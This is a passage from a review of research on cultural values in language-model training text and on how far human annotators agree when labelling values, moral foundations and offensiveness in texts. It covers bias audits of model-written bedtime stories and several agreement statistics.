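The researchers also compared places that share a language. The mix of topics differed between Egyptian and Moroccan pages in Arabic, and between Indian and American pages in English, by roughly 40 times what they would expect from sampling noise. So a collection balanced by language may still lean towards one country's concerns. It is less clear how much of the difference is cultural, because a few large websites could also produce it.

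Developers would need tests for each place to see whether gaps in the text matter. Al Ghussin and colleagues reviewed 277 cultural tests for language models and found none for 56 of the 266 combinations. Eighteen of those 56 involved values.

### Bedtime stories written by models

Language models will have written some of the stories in future training sets. Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Tales*, audited 5,531 short bedtime stories written by GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral. They worded their prompts as a parent might, such as "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." Other prompts mentioned the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion.

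Stories for daughters contained 55.26% more descriptions of the main character's appearance than stories for sons. The words most closely associated with girls included "hair" and "gentle", while those for boys included "adventurous" and "brave". In their folk-tale paper, Wu and colleagues hoped that language models could write new tales without the old gender stereotypes. The models Rooein and colleagues tested did not avoid these stereotypes when parents simply asked for a story.

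The models also treated nationalities differently. About 61% of the stories for Egyptian parents took place in a desert, although nearly all Egyptians live along the Nile or in its delta. For parents who called themselves Middle Eastern, the figure was 76%. When the parent was white, 74% of the stories had a magical setting. Rooein and colleagues say that stories for non-Western children emphasized heritage, tradition and family far more than those for Western children. A dataset builder who labelled these stories with Schwartz's values might conclude that non-Western families care more about tradition, when the labels would reflect what the models associate with those families.

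The audit doesn't show how far the models exaggerate, because it doesn't compare their stories with those that parents in these countries tell. A mother who mentions that she is Kenyan may want a story set in Kenya rather than one about a Western wizard. It would be more worrying if the models reduced each country to the same few details. There is some sign of this, since 99% of the stories for Tajik parents took place in the mountains, though Tajikistan is very mountainous.

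In another test, a program used the text of stories to classify them as written for families in developed or developing countries, with 89% accuracy. Always choosing the more common category would have been 54% accurate. The researchers had removed words such as "girl" and "boy", but they do not mention removing characters' names. Names such as Kofi or Mei could have been strong clues even if the stories expressed the same values.

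Two people annotated 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o annotated the rest, including many it had written. On a similarity scale where 100 means identical, the two people's descriptions of the main character scored 84.52 with each other, and GPT-4o's scored 75.49 with theirs. These figures are not corrected for chance. Heroes of bedtime stories are nearly always kind and curious, so two lists of their qualities would look similar even if they described different stories.

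All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But stories from older models are already online, where companies that collect training text can find them. If enough of these stories get into training sets, later models will learn about Egyptian childhood partly from the desert settings in earlier models' stories. *Losing our Tail, Again* warned of this kind of loop. Rooein and colleagues did not measure how many such stories reach training sets.

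### From counts to what a model learns

None of these audits trained a model on the texts it examined, so none can show what a model would learn from them. Developers rarely use a collection unchanged. They discard pages they judge to be poor and may repeat others many times, and most then train the model further on examples of how it should answer. A story that makes up a tiny fraction of the collection could have a large effect if it also appears in that later training.

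A model may also learn a different lesson from a text than an auditor would, just as Wu and Piper found that readers in different countries draw different lessons from the same story. A thousand accounts of forced marriage could teach a model that forced marriage is normal or that people condemn it, depending on what the accounts say and what else is in the training data. A model can also learn about a culture from text in other languages. With only 546 pages of Chichewa, it would probably write the language badly, but it might still learn a good deal about Malawian weddings from pages in English, though much of that information could come from visitors.

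## How far annotators agree on the values in a passage

Audits rely on human readers to judge which values a text expresses, and published figures for their agreement range from almost none to very high. Some texts express their values more clearly than others, but the figures also depend on how researchers chose the texts, worded the task and calculated agreement.

### A thousand Americans reading X

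In one of the largest studies, by Epstein and colleagues, 1,079 people in the United States rated 5,211 posts from X. Each person read 30 posts, so a typical post had six readers. Readers scored each post on each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 (not expressed at all) to 6 (strongly expressed).

The raters first practised on four invented posts that clearly expressed particular values, and could not continue until they had answered correctly. They then took a test on four more posts, and anyone with fewer than two correct answers had to stop. The pass mark was low. If each question had two possible answers, someone who guessed would pass about 69% of the time.

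To measure agreement, the researchers ranked the 19 values by each rater's scores for a post, then calculated the correlation between two raters' rankings of the same post. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It rose to 0.26 when the researchers compared each person with the average of everyone else who had read the post. Some rise was likely because averaging reduces the effect of individual differences.

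The rank correlation exaggerates the disagreement. Suppose one rater gives only tradition a 1 and another gives only conformity a 1, with every other value at 0. They agree that the post expresses almost none of the values, but their correlation is slightly below zero. If both raters give every value a 0, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined, and the researchers had to leave such pairs out. Epstein and colleagues call the measure extremely conservative for these reasons.

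The researchers also calculated how far each rater's score was from the average of the other raters' scores. The typical distance was 1.11 points, but it varied widely between values. The table shows some of these distances beside the average scores people gave. It separates the posts that GPT-4o had flagged for a value, when the researchers were looking for examples of it, from all the others.

| Value | Distance from other raters | Average score, flagged posts | Average score, other posts |
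|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 1.62 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Benevolence–caring | 1.62 | 2.55 | 1.24 |
| Tradition | 1.17 | 1.68 | 0.68 |
| Universalism–nature | 0.74 | 3.08 | 0.47 |
| Security–personal | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

Raters hardly ever saw personal security in the posts, which is the main reason they seem to agree about it most. Care for nature is a better example of real agreement, because raters gave fairly similar scores and scored the flagged posts much higher than the rest.

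For humility, by contrast, the flagged posts scored barely higher than the others, so people and GPT-4o were apparently looking for different things. People also disagreed widely with each other. By a rough calculation, someone who rated every post 0 for humility would have been about 1.4 points from the other raters' average, closer than the typical rater was. This can happen when some people see a lot of humility in a post and others see none.

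Some raters explained their choices. One post warned that a solar storm was about to reach Earth. One rater saw concern for others in it, because the writer was passing on useful news, while another thought of the northern lights and chose humility and the appreciation of nature. In another post, a professional American football player thanked the teacher he had when he was about nine. One rater saw caring and dependability, and another saw achievement, explaining, "It is about his success." Both had understood the post but noticed different parts of it.

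The researchers then tested whether people tended to notice their own values in posts. People who held a value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post for 8 of the 19 values: achievement, stimulation, and both kinds of power, of self-direction and of security. Chance would produce about one such result in 19 tests, so the effect is probably real. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. For example, an ambitious reader might see a post as a story of success, while another reader sees it as a story of gratitude.

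Some people also choose high numbers on any scale, whether they are rating themselves or a post, and this could produce a similar pattern. But that habit should affect nearly every value, and the study found no link between self-ratings and post ratings for tradition or for any form of benevolence or universalism.

Republicans were also more likely than others to see hedonism, stimulation, humility, care for nature and both kinds of self-direction. Age had a detectable link to only one value, avoiding upsetting other people. Such links can be statistically reliable and still explain little of the disagreement over a typical post. All the raters lived in the United States, so differences between countries cannot explain much of it either.

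### Texts that make the choice easier

Agreement was much higher in a Russian-language study, *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, July 2026). The study had 12 annotators label 1,000 short texts, with two annotators for each text. Annotators had to choose the one value from Schwartz's original ten that the text expressed most clearly, and they could consult a guide with definitions and examples throughout. The two annotators chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts (kappa = 0.58).

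However, people saw only texts that two language models had already found clear. The researchers started with 70,649 texts, many about sensitive topics, and had one model label them. A second model labelled 43,165 of the same texts, and the two models chose the same value for only 14,516, about a third. The researchers then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value from that third. One of them says, in translation, that people should study and gain knowledge independently, which is easy to recognise as self-direction.

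Even with these texts, the two annotators disagreed on 376 out of 1,000. When they agreed, they nearly always chose the models' label (611 texts out of 624). In another 339 texts, only one annotator chose it. So the models' label was usually a reasonable reading, but for about a third of the texts only one of the two annotators thought it was the best. In some of these texts, both annotators may have seen the same two values and differed only about which was stronger. Because each had to choose one value, that would count as a disagreement.

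Agreement was higher still in a study of text written by language models. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) examined whether models' advice on personal dilemmas fits their stated values. Two people checked which of the ten values appeared in the models' writing. Their kappa was 0.75 on whether a value was present, and 0.81 when they also recorded whether the text encouraged the value, discouraged it or discussed it neutrally.

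The models received definitions of the ten values with each dilemma, so their advice probably followed the wording of those definitions more closely than a stranger's post on X would. Such texts are useful for checking whether annotators understand the definitions, but we can infer little from the result about how they would label a novel or a folk tale.

### Two studies with the same list of values

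The two annotators who disagreed about the values in the argument for a multi-party system were labelling a dataset called Touché23-ValueEval. One chose universalism, and the other chose achievement and personal security. According to Homayounirad and colleagues, the dataset contains 9,324 arguments from sources such as newspaper editorials, religious texts and political discussions. Its 39 annotators could attach any number of labels from a list of 54 narrow values based on Schwartz's work.

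*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) cites an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for an earlier version of this dataset. That is moderate agreement, so the split over the multi-party system was not a rare exception, but annotators must often have agreed about other arguments.

Another team used the same 54 values and found almost no agreement. For *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) asked five computer science students from Europe to label 50 survey answers in which residents of a Dutch municipality explained their choices about energy policy. The researchers grouped the 54 values into 20 before comparing the labels, which should have raised agreement because students who chose closely related values would then count as agreeing. Fleiss' kappa was still only 0.014, about what random labelling would produce.

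Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same students reached a kappa of 0.51 when they labelled the topic of each answer. Their kappa for the emotions in the answers was only 0.004. The instructions may have lowered agreement by reminding the students that their judgements were subjective and should reflect their individual perspectives. A student who follows that advice has no reason to consider how other people would read the answer. The students could also attach as many labels as they liked, so one might list a single value for an answer where another listed four.

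Five people and 50 short answers are too few to support a general conclusion. But the two results are so far apart that using the same list of values does not guarantee a similar level of agreement.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Borenstein and colleagues also ran two small tests on Reddit posts and comments. In the first, three people ranked sets of three texts by how closely they related to a given value. In the second, two people judged whether each of 200 texts was for a value, against it, or neutral or unrelated.

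Other researchers have asked annotators to label moral foundations instead of Schwartz's values. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compares three large collections. Trained coders labelled two of them, the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus and the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, and crowd workers labelled the third, a set of extracts from American news outlets such as CNN and Fox News. For *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled Portuguese tweets, using separate labels for each virtue and its opposite, such as care and harm.

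| Study or collection | Texts | Labels | Annotators | Choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 5,211 posts on X | 19 values | 1,079 in the US | Score for every value | Rank correlation 0.20 |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | 1,000 Russian texts | 10 values | 12, two per text | One value, forced | Kappa 0.58 |
| Rakshit and colleagues | Text by language models | 10 values | 2 | Any number | Kappa 0.75 (presence), 0.81 (with stance) |
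| ValueEval, earlier version | Arguments | 54 values | Western crowd workers | Any number | Alpha 0.49 |
| Dobrinoiu and colleagues | 50 Dutch survey answers | 54 values in 20 groups | 5 European students | Any number | Fleiss' kappa 0.014 |
| Borenstein and colleagues, ranking | Reddit texts in threes | 10 values | 3 | Order of three texts | Rank correlation 0.63 |
| Borenstein and colleagues, stance | 200 Reddit texts | 10 values | 2 | For, against or neutral | Kappa 0.47 |
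| Twitter corpus | 33,686 tweets | 5 foundations | 23 trained coders | Any number | Adjusted kappa 0.52–0.71 |
| Reddit corpus | 17,885 comments | 5 foundations | 6 trained coders | Any number | Adjusted kappa 0.64–0.83 |
| News extracts | 54,867 extracts | 5 foundations | 654 crowd workers | Positive labels only | Adjusted kappa 0.33–0.44 |
| Trager and colleagues | 1,067 Portuguese tweets | 10 virtues and vices | 2 native speakers | Up to three | Kappa above 0.6, after discussion |

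Even two figures with the same name in the last column can measure different things, so the column doesn't show that people agree about moral foundations and disagree about Schwartz's values. Epstein and colleagues and Borenstein and colleagues both report rank correlations, but Epstein and colleagues measured agreement on which of 19 values a post expresses most, while Borenstein and colleagues measured agreement on which of three posts best fits one value. Borenstein and colleagues also made their task easier by including in each set of three one text that their model linked to the value with high confidence, one for which its confidence was low, and one it classified as unrelated.

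Rare labels can lower kappa, and kappa is undefined when the label never varies. Rakshit and colleagues had two people check 202 rewritten dilemmas, and on one question both people gave the same answer for every dilemma. They agreed perfectly, but the agreement expected by chance was also 100%, so the formula for kappa divides zero by zero. On another question, kappa was −0.005, perhaps because nearly all the answers were the same.

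The number of options also affects kappa. In the study by Rakshit and colleagues, kappa went up when annotators judged a text's stance as well as whether a value was present. If both figures come from the same texts, the annotators cannot have agreed more often on the harder question, because two people who agree about stance must also agree that the value is present.

The correction for chance can explain the rise. Suppose a value is absent half the time, encouraged a quarter of the time, discouraged an eighth, and neutral an eighth. Two annotators would agree by chance on whether the value is present 50% of the time, but on which of the four options applies only 34% of the time. If they agree on 87.4% of labels in both cases, kappa is 0.75 for presence and 0.81 for the four options.

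The Russian study had ten equally common values, so its annotators would have agreed by chance only about 10% of the time. They actually agreed 62.4% of the time. If they had instead answered yes or no about one value that half the texts express, they would have needed 79% agreement to reach the same kappa.

### Does training make annotators agree?

On what one might call the measurement view, low agreement is mostly the fault of vague definitions and inexperienced annotators. A passage usually does express particular values, and better instructions would help people find them. If this is right, trained coders should agree more than crowd workers do, and Skorski and Landowska's comparison suggests that they do:

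| Collection | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Any moral content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, trained coders | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Reddit, trained coders | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| News, crowd workers | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 | – |

These figures are a kind of kappa that adjusts for how common each label is. For a yes-or-no label, the formula is

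adjusted kappa = 2 × raw agreement − 1

The trained coders' 0.71 for care on Twitter therefore means they agreed about 86% of the time, while the crowd's 0.33 means about 67%.

The adjustment avoids the penalty for rare labels, but it can greatly overstate agreement. Suppose 5% of comments concern sanctity, and two coders each mark 5% of comments at random. They would agree on 90.5% of comments, nearly all of which neither had marked. Their adjusted kappa would be 0.81, but their Cohen's kappa would be 0. The Reddit coders' 0.83 for sanctity may therefore be much weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

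The last column of the table shows that trained coders disagreed on about a third of texts over whether there was any moral content. There is no comparable figure for the crowd workers, because their labels recorded only the moral content they found. The Russian annotators had to choose a value for every text, so they never judged whether one was present.

Under the training guidelines for the Twitter corpus, coders had to pick up weak signals of moral feeling without speculating about what the writer meant. Skorski and Landowska describe a post that asked whether Emmanuel Macron, the French president, should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No human annotator marked the post as moral, but the language model Claude Sonnet 4 labelled it as expressing care, fairness and authority. An independent expert agreed with the models in most cases of this kind. This is some evidence that people miss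 moral signals, though the expert reviewed only posts where the models had found much more than the people had.

Skorski and Landowska also estimated how often annotators were wrong. They used a statistical method that assumes each text has one correct label and each annotator has typical error rates, and then finds the labels and error rates that best fit all the data. Annotators who usually agree with others have more influence on the result. Averaged over the five foundations, the estimates were:

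| | Twitter, trained coders | Reddit, trained coders | News, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a foundation that was present | 51% | 50% | 58% |
| Marked a foundation that was absent | 8% | 6% | 15% |

By this estimate, trained coders still missed about half of the moral content in the texts. That was only slightly better than the crowd, but they raised at most about half as many false alarms. If the comparison is fair, training mainly taught coders to be cautious. But the crowd may have had a harder task, because news reports tend to state moral opinions less openly than tweets do. The method also assumes that each text has one correct label, which perspectivists deny. They could say that some of the "misses" are legitimate readings by people who saw no moral claim in the text.

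Discussion between annotators is better evidence for the measurement view, because it shows that some of the original disagreement came from confusion about what the researchers wanted. Borenstein and colleagues' two annotators started with a kappa of 0.47 for stance, then talked through their disagreements and settled all 200 texts. Trager and colleagues say that one round of discussion cleared up misunderstandings about the task and raised their scores. Their final kappas were between 0.61 and 0.80 for seven labels and above 0.80 for the other four, including "non-moral".

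Once annotators have discussed a text, their labels are no longer independent, because one may have persuaded the other or simply given in. A better test would be to add whatever the discussion clarified to the instructions, then give them to two people who took no part in it. If they agreed as well as the original pair did after talking, the agreement could be attributed to the instructions.

Even high agreement would not prove that the labels match what most readers see. If coders had to mark loyalty whenever a text mentions a flag, they would agree almost perfectly, even on a text by someone who finds flags ridiculous. A coding guide written in one country can similarly include that country's assumptions, and high agreement among the coders would hide them.

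Definitions and practice don't always bring annotators close to agreement. The Russian annotators had a guide to consult and unusually clear texts, but still disagreed more than a third of the time. Epstein and colleagues' raters disagreed about humility even after passing their practice questions. Longer training might have helped, but neither study compared trained and untrained annotators on the same texts.

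The measurement view is hardest to test across cultures, because multilingual datasets often have few annotators per language. Trager and colleagues also collected tweets in English, Italian and Persian, but only one person labelled the tweets in each language. The Persian tweets contain relatively many words marked for authority, and the Italian tweets relatively many marked for subversion. This difference might reflect how Iranians and Italians write about politics, which tweets the researchers selected, or how the two annotators understood the guide.

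## Where the disagreement comes from

Suppose a passage says that a woman turned down a job abroad and stayed near her elderly father. One annotator labels it tradition and another labels it benevolence. They may come from different societies, one that sees her choice as an ordinary duty and another that sees it as unusual devotion. They may share a culture but have different outlooks, perhaps because one of them has looked after a parent. The passage is also ambiguous, since it doesn't give the woman's reasons. Or one annotator may have clicked on the wrong label.

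An agreement score counts all four cases the same way. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the two labels cannot both be right. Both labels can probably be right in the case of the woman and her father, unless one was a slip. Researchers have tried to separate the four sources with different study designs, but no design isolates its source perfectly.

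| Source | Design that helps to isolate it | What can still get mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Compare pairs of annotators from one group with pairs from different groups | Translation, and who volunteers in each country |
| Individual outlook | Predict labels from annotators' traits and earlier labels | Habits such as always choosing high numbers |
| Ambiguity | Ask the same person again some weeks later | Memory, boredom and real changes of mind |
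| Error | Have annotators check their own and each other's reasons | Pressure to agree with the majority |

Most studies of this kind use tasks that only resemble value labelling, such as judging whether a comment is offensive or whether one sentence follows from another. Wu and Piper's study of story morals is much closer to value labelling.

### Fourteen novels in fourteen languages

Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels from Wikipedia, one novel from each of 14 countries, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. For each combination of story and language, they recruited three readers online who were fluent in the language and lived in a matching region. Each reader wrote the moral of the story, which gave 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 morals.

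For a Dutch detective novel, a Czech reader wrote "Even an old hand can make a mistake", a Korean reader wrote "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy", and a Hungarian reader wrote "Selflessness means a lot". National character may not explain these differences, since two Czech readers might differ just as much. To find out whether it does, one has to compare the differences between countries with the differences within them.

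The researchers compared the morals using programs that turn a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of morals for the same story. This measure is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Morals in different languages had a baseline similarity of 0.42, and morals in the same language scored only 0.011 higher (p = 0.054, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance).

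That difference is very small compared with the variation within a language, where similarity scores for two readers had a standard deviation of about 0.15. By a rough calculation, a random pair of morals from the same language would be more similar than a random pair from different languages about 52% of the time. Knowing that two readers share a language therefore barely helps predict whether they will draw the same lesson.

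It is less clear whether the difference is real. An appendix to the paper reports a difference of about the same size with a p-value of 0.005, which would be significant. Both p-values may also be too low. Each moral appears in 41 pairs, so one unusual moral could affect dozens of comparisons, and the statistical model doesn't account for this.

Even if the difference between languages is real, it might not be cultural, because readers of the same language also read the same translation and may have borrowed the same words from it. Wu and Piper tested whether readers of a translated summary agreed with each other more or less than readers of the original did, and found no significant effect. But the standard error of that test was 0.021, about twice the size of the difference between languages, so the test could have missed a translation effect as large as that difference.

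The study may also underestimate the influence of culture. Eight of the 14 countries are European, so nearly a third of the language pairings compare one European country with another. The readers all used the same online platform for paid surveys, and its users in different countries may be more alike than the wider populations of those countries. With only one story per country, the results depend heavily on which stories the researchers chose. A Wikipedia summary also leaves out most of what a novelist does to make readers admire or dislike a character.

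The researchers also replaced about 12% of the morals because they looked too much like language model output. This was a sensible precaution, but a person can also write a conventional moral like "jealousy destroys lives", so the check may have removed some human answers along with the artificial ones. Wu and Piper warn against treating their results as general findings about cultures.

The researchers found another small sign of cultural influence when they asked new readers to choose between pairs of morals for five of the stories. Readers strongly preferred morals written for the story they had just read over those written for another story. They also slightly preferred morals from their own language and country, even though the researchers had translated every moral an extra time to hide its origin. Each type of comparison had only about 210 answers, so this slight preference could easily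 be partly due to chance.

### The same task for language models

Wu and Piper also had language models write morals for the same summaries. These are the average similarities for people and for the two largest models:

| Pair of morals for the same story | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two people, same language | 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-4o, same language | 0.47 |
| A person and Gemini 2.5, same language | 0.47 |
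| Two people, different languages | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 in two languages | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o in two languages | 0.68 |

The morals that the models gave for the stories were closer to people's morals than people's were to each other. The researchers suggest that the large models produce something near the average human answer. Similarly, if one person guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets and another guesses 200, a guess of 150 is closer to each of them than they are to each other. The result therefore does not mean that the models understood the stories better. Readers in the preference survey preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones.

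The morals the models wrote varied much less from language to language. For the Dutch detective story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in at least 12 of its 14 morals and Gemini used it in 7. Wu and Piper take this as a sign that the models lack cultural sensitivity.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, though, because two human morals in different languages came from two people, while two GPT-4o morals came from one model. A single person who speaks Czech and Korean would probably also give similar answers in both. People who shared a language were hardly more alike in their answers than people who didn't, so most of the human variety came from differences between individuals. A model could lack that variety without being insensitive to culture. A fairer test would have each model answer several times per language and check whether its answers differ more between languages than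 within them.

The models and the human readers also had different instructions. The models had to imagine being a native speaker from the country and express "values that are important and widely accepted in your culture", so a model that followed its instructions would avoid unusual values. Human readers had to give the central lesson of the story.

The last part of the study concerned Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o and Gemini, not people, decided which values each moral expressed. In this table, the first figure in each cell comes from GPT-4o's labels and the second from Gemini's:

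| Value | Morals by people | Morals by GPT-4o | Morals by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17% / 65% | 45% / 73% | 24% / 70% |
| Self-direction | 16% / 42% | 43% / 65% | 33% / 62% |
| Achievement | 4% / 14% | 2% / 17% | 4% / 17% |
| Hedonism | 3% / 9% | 1% / 7% | 1% / 6% |
| Power | 3% / 7% | 2% / 2% | 1% / 3% |

The researchers conclude that models overuse common values, such as security, and neglect rarer ones. Both sets of labels support this for power and hedonism, but the numbers are very small. GPT-4o found hedonism in only two of the 196 morals it wrote. For achievement, Gemini's labels suggest the opposite. The models also tended to write longer morals than people did, which leaves more room for extra values.

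GPT-4o labeled 17% of the human morals as expressing security, while Gemini labeled 65% of the same morals that way. The models seem to have had different thresholds for marking a value as present, and that kind of disagreement has little to do with culture or the passage.

### Offensiveness in 21 countries

Research on offensive language offers a larger comparison within and between groups. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate 4,554 English-language online comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment. The study measured offensiveness rather than values, but people's ideas of what is offensive presumably depend on what they think deserves respect.

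The researchers calculated how well people agreed with others from their own region and with people from other regions. They corrected both scores for chance and used unrounded figures to calculate the ratio between them.

| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
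| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| China and its neighbours | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

In the first six regions, people agreed with each other significantly more than with outsiders. Region therefore matters, but agreement was very low even within a region. North Americans disagreed with each other about 86% as often as they would by chance, and with people elsewhere about 89% as often. The researchers chose half the comments because earlier labellers had disagreed about them, and another 40% because they mentioned groups such as Muslims or transgender people. Agreement on ordinary comments would probably be higher.

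Region may be too crude a measure of what people believe, so Davani and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory and grouped them into six clusters by their answers. Members of one cluster agreed with each other more than people in any region did (0.18). But members of the cluster that cared least about most of the moral foundations agreed with each other less than with outsiders (0.07 against 0.10). People can give similar answers about morality in general and still disagree about which comments are offensive.

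Comments mentioning social groups seemed to divide the regions most. For each comment, the standard deviation of the eight regions' majority verdicts measured how much the regions disagreed. It averaged 0.47 for comments about social groups, 0.41 for those chosen because of past disagreement, and 0.31 for those that expressed moral sentiments. For example, a comment that compared same-sex marriage to adultery and theft offended most raters in four regions, while most raters in the other four were not offended.

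However, a region's verdict could depend on just three people. If opinion about a comment were evenly split in every region and each verdict were a simple yes or no, the eight verdicts would have a standard deviation of about 0.46 by chance alone. People in the same region may therefore disagree about comments on social groups as much as people in different regions do.

Some of the differences between regions may also come from misunderstandings. Participants could say that they did not understand a comment, and the researchers left those answers out. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said this about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in China and its neighbours. Native speakers are unlikely to understand English comments less well than others do. More likely, some people elsewhere were reluctant to admit confusion and guessed, and their guesses would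 look like cultural differences in the data.

### Can traits predict a person's labels?

Researchers can compare groups to see how much a shared background contributes to agreement, or test whether knowing someone's background helps a program predict that person's labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, ran the second kind of test with 5,002 Americans who had judged whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator, trained on about 22 of that person's judgements. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation.

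The extra components made no significant difference. For women, the score rose from 62.23 to 62.25 out of 100, and for men it fell from 68.00 to 67.66. As a check, the researchers assigned people to groups at random, and these groups worked just as well as the real ones.

The ecological fallacy in the title is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average also holds for each member. Earlier research found that white annotators are on average more likely to call African-American English toxic, but we can't infer from this what a particular white annotator will say. The result is consistent with demographic traits affecting judgements, because the model already had examples of each person's judgements, which would reflect any effect of age or gender.

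In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed this by also testing a language model on annotators whose ratings were not in its training data. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained the model to predict each rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

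For annotators who were in the training data, demographic details helped the model a little, and the identification number helped much more. Adding the details to the number didn't help further. For new annotators, the details hardly helped at all. The researchers traced the small improvement from demographic details mainly to people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, so the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

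These results suggest that individuals matter much more than the demographic groups researchers usually record. But an identification number captures how a person uses the scale, such as rarely choosing the top or often clicking the middle option, as well as her outlook. It also captures culture, because a person's labels reflect her religion, home town and upbringing whether or not anyone recorded them. All the annotators in both studies lived in the United States, so the results don't show how much knowing someone's country would help.

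There is less evidence of this kind about values. In Epstein and colleagues' study, people tended to see some of their own values in posts, which suggests that individual outlook contributes to disagreement. But Homayounirad and colleagues had little success predicting which values particular annotators would see in an argument.

### Asking the same person twice

If annotators have stable outlooks, they should give the same label when they see a passage again. Researchers in natural language processing seldom check this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers in the field and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

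They then ran their own test with 16 Americans, who labelled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The texts came from four existing datasets, and earlier annotators had disagreed about each text. In the entailment task, people judged whether one sentence follows from another. In the reference task, they judged whether a word such as "it" refers to anything.

| Task | Agreement with another person | Agreement with oneself |
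|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Reference | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People's answers differed from someone else's about 33% of the time and from their own earlier answers about 26% of the time. So much of the disagreement would probably remain even if everyone had the same outlook and culture. Studies that collect each label only once cannot measure how often people change their own answers. When two readers from the same country wrote different morals in Wu and Piper's study, their outlooks may have differed, but either reader might also have written something else two weeks later.

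Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that comparing annotators' agreement with each other to their agreement with themselves would reveal why people disagree. If annotators stick to their own labels but differ from each other, they probably have different perspectives. If they also contradict themselves, the text is probably ambiguous or the annotators are careless. To test this, two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no detectable relation to the agreement figures. The two researchers' agreement with each other was also low, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

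Inconsistent labels can come from experts as well as from careless crowd workers. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled each episode's function in the plot, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The episodes began in much the same places each time (kappa = 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels often changed (kappa = 0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had invented them.

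Many of the changes were small. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same function one step earlier or later than before. An annotator who switches from tradition to conformity, its neighbour on Schwartz's circle, may be making a similarly small change. The study covered only one reader, and it looked at plot functions rather than values, but it makes it harder to assume that a trained annotator has one settled reading of a story.

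### Asking for reasons

Researchers can also ask annotators to explain their labels and later to check the explanations. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged 500 pairs of sentences, saying whether, given the first sentence, the second was true, false or undecided. They could choose more than one answer and had to give a reason for each. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's reasons, including their own, without names attached, and marked the ones that made sense.

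According to the first sentence in one pair, newspapers may charge only five or six cents for each preprint; according to the second, preprints can cost up to $5. One annotator called the second sentence true, apparently mistaking cents for dollars, and later rejected that answer. Another called it false and also changed their mind, although two colleagues still thought the reason for that answer made sense. All four accepted the explanation that the first sentence gives only a low price and doesn't give the highest.

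The researchers counted a label as an error if no annotator who had chosen it still stood by their reason. At least one label was an error in 37.6% of the pairs. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the reasons that annotators had rejected on rereading their own work, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only the reasons that most of the other annotators accepted. Even then, the pairs had an average of 1.28 acceptable labels each, so errors could not explain all the disagreement.

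Letting annotators remove each other's labels is bound to raise agreement, but it is risky when the labels describe values. Suppose three annotators from one country and one from another label the passage about the woman and her father. The three may reject the fourth's reason only because they have never lived where a daughter's duty is taken for granted, and a cultural difference would then be recorded as an error. Letting annotators withdraw only their own labels avoids this, although someone who sees that three others disagree may still feel pressure to withdraw theirs.

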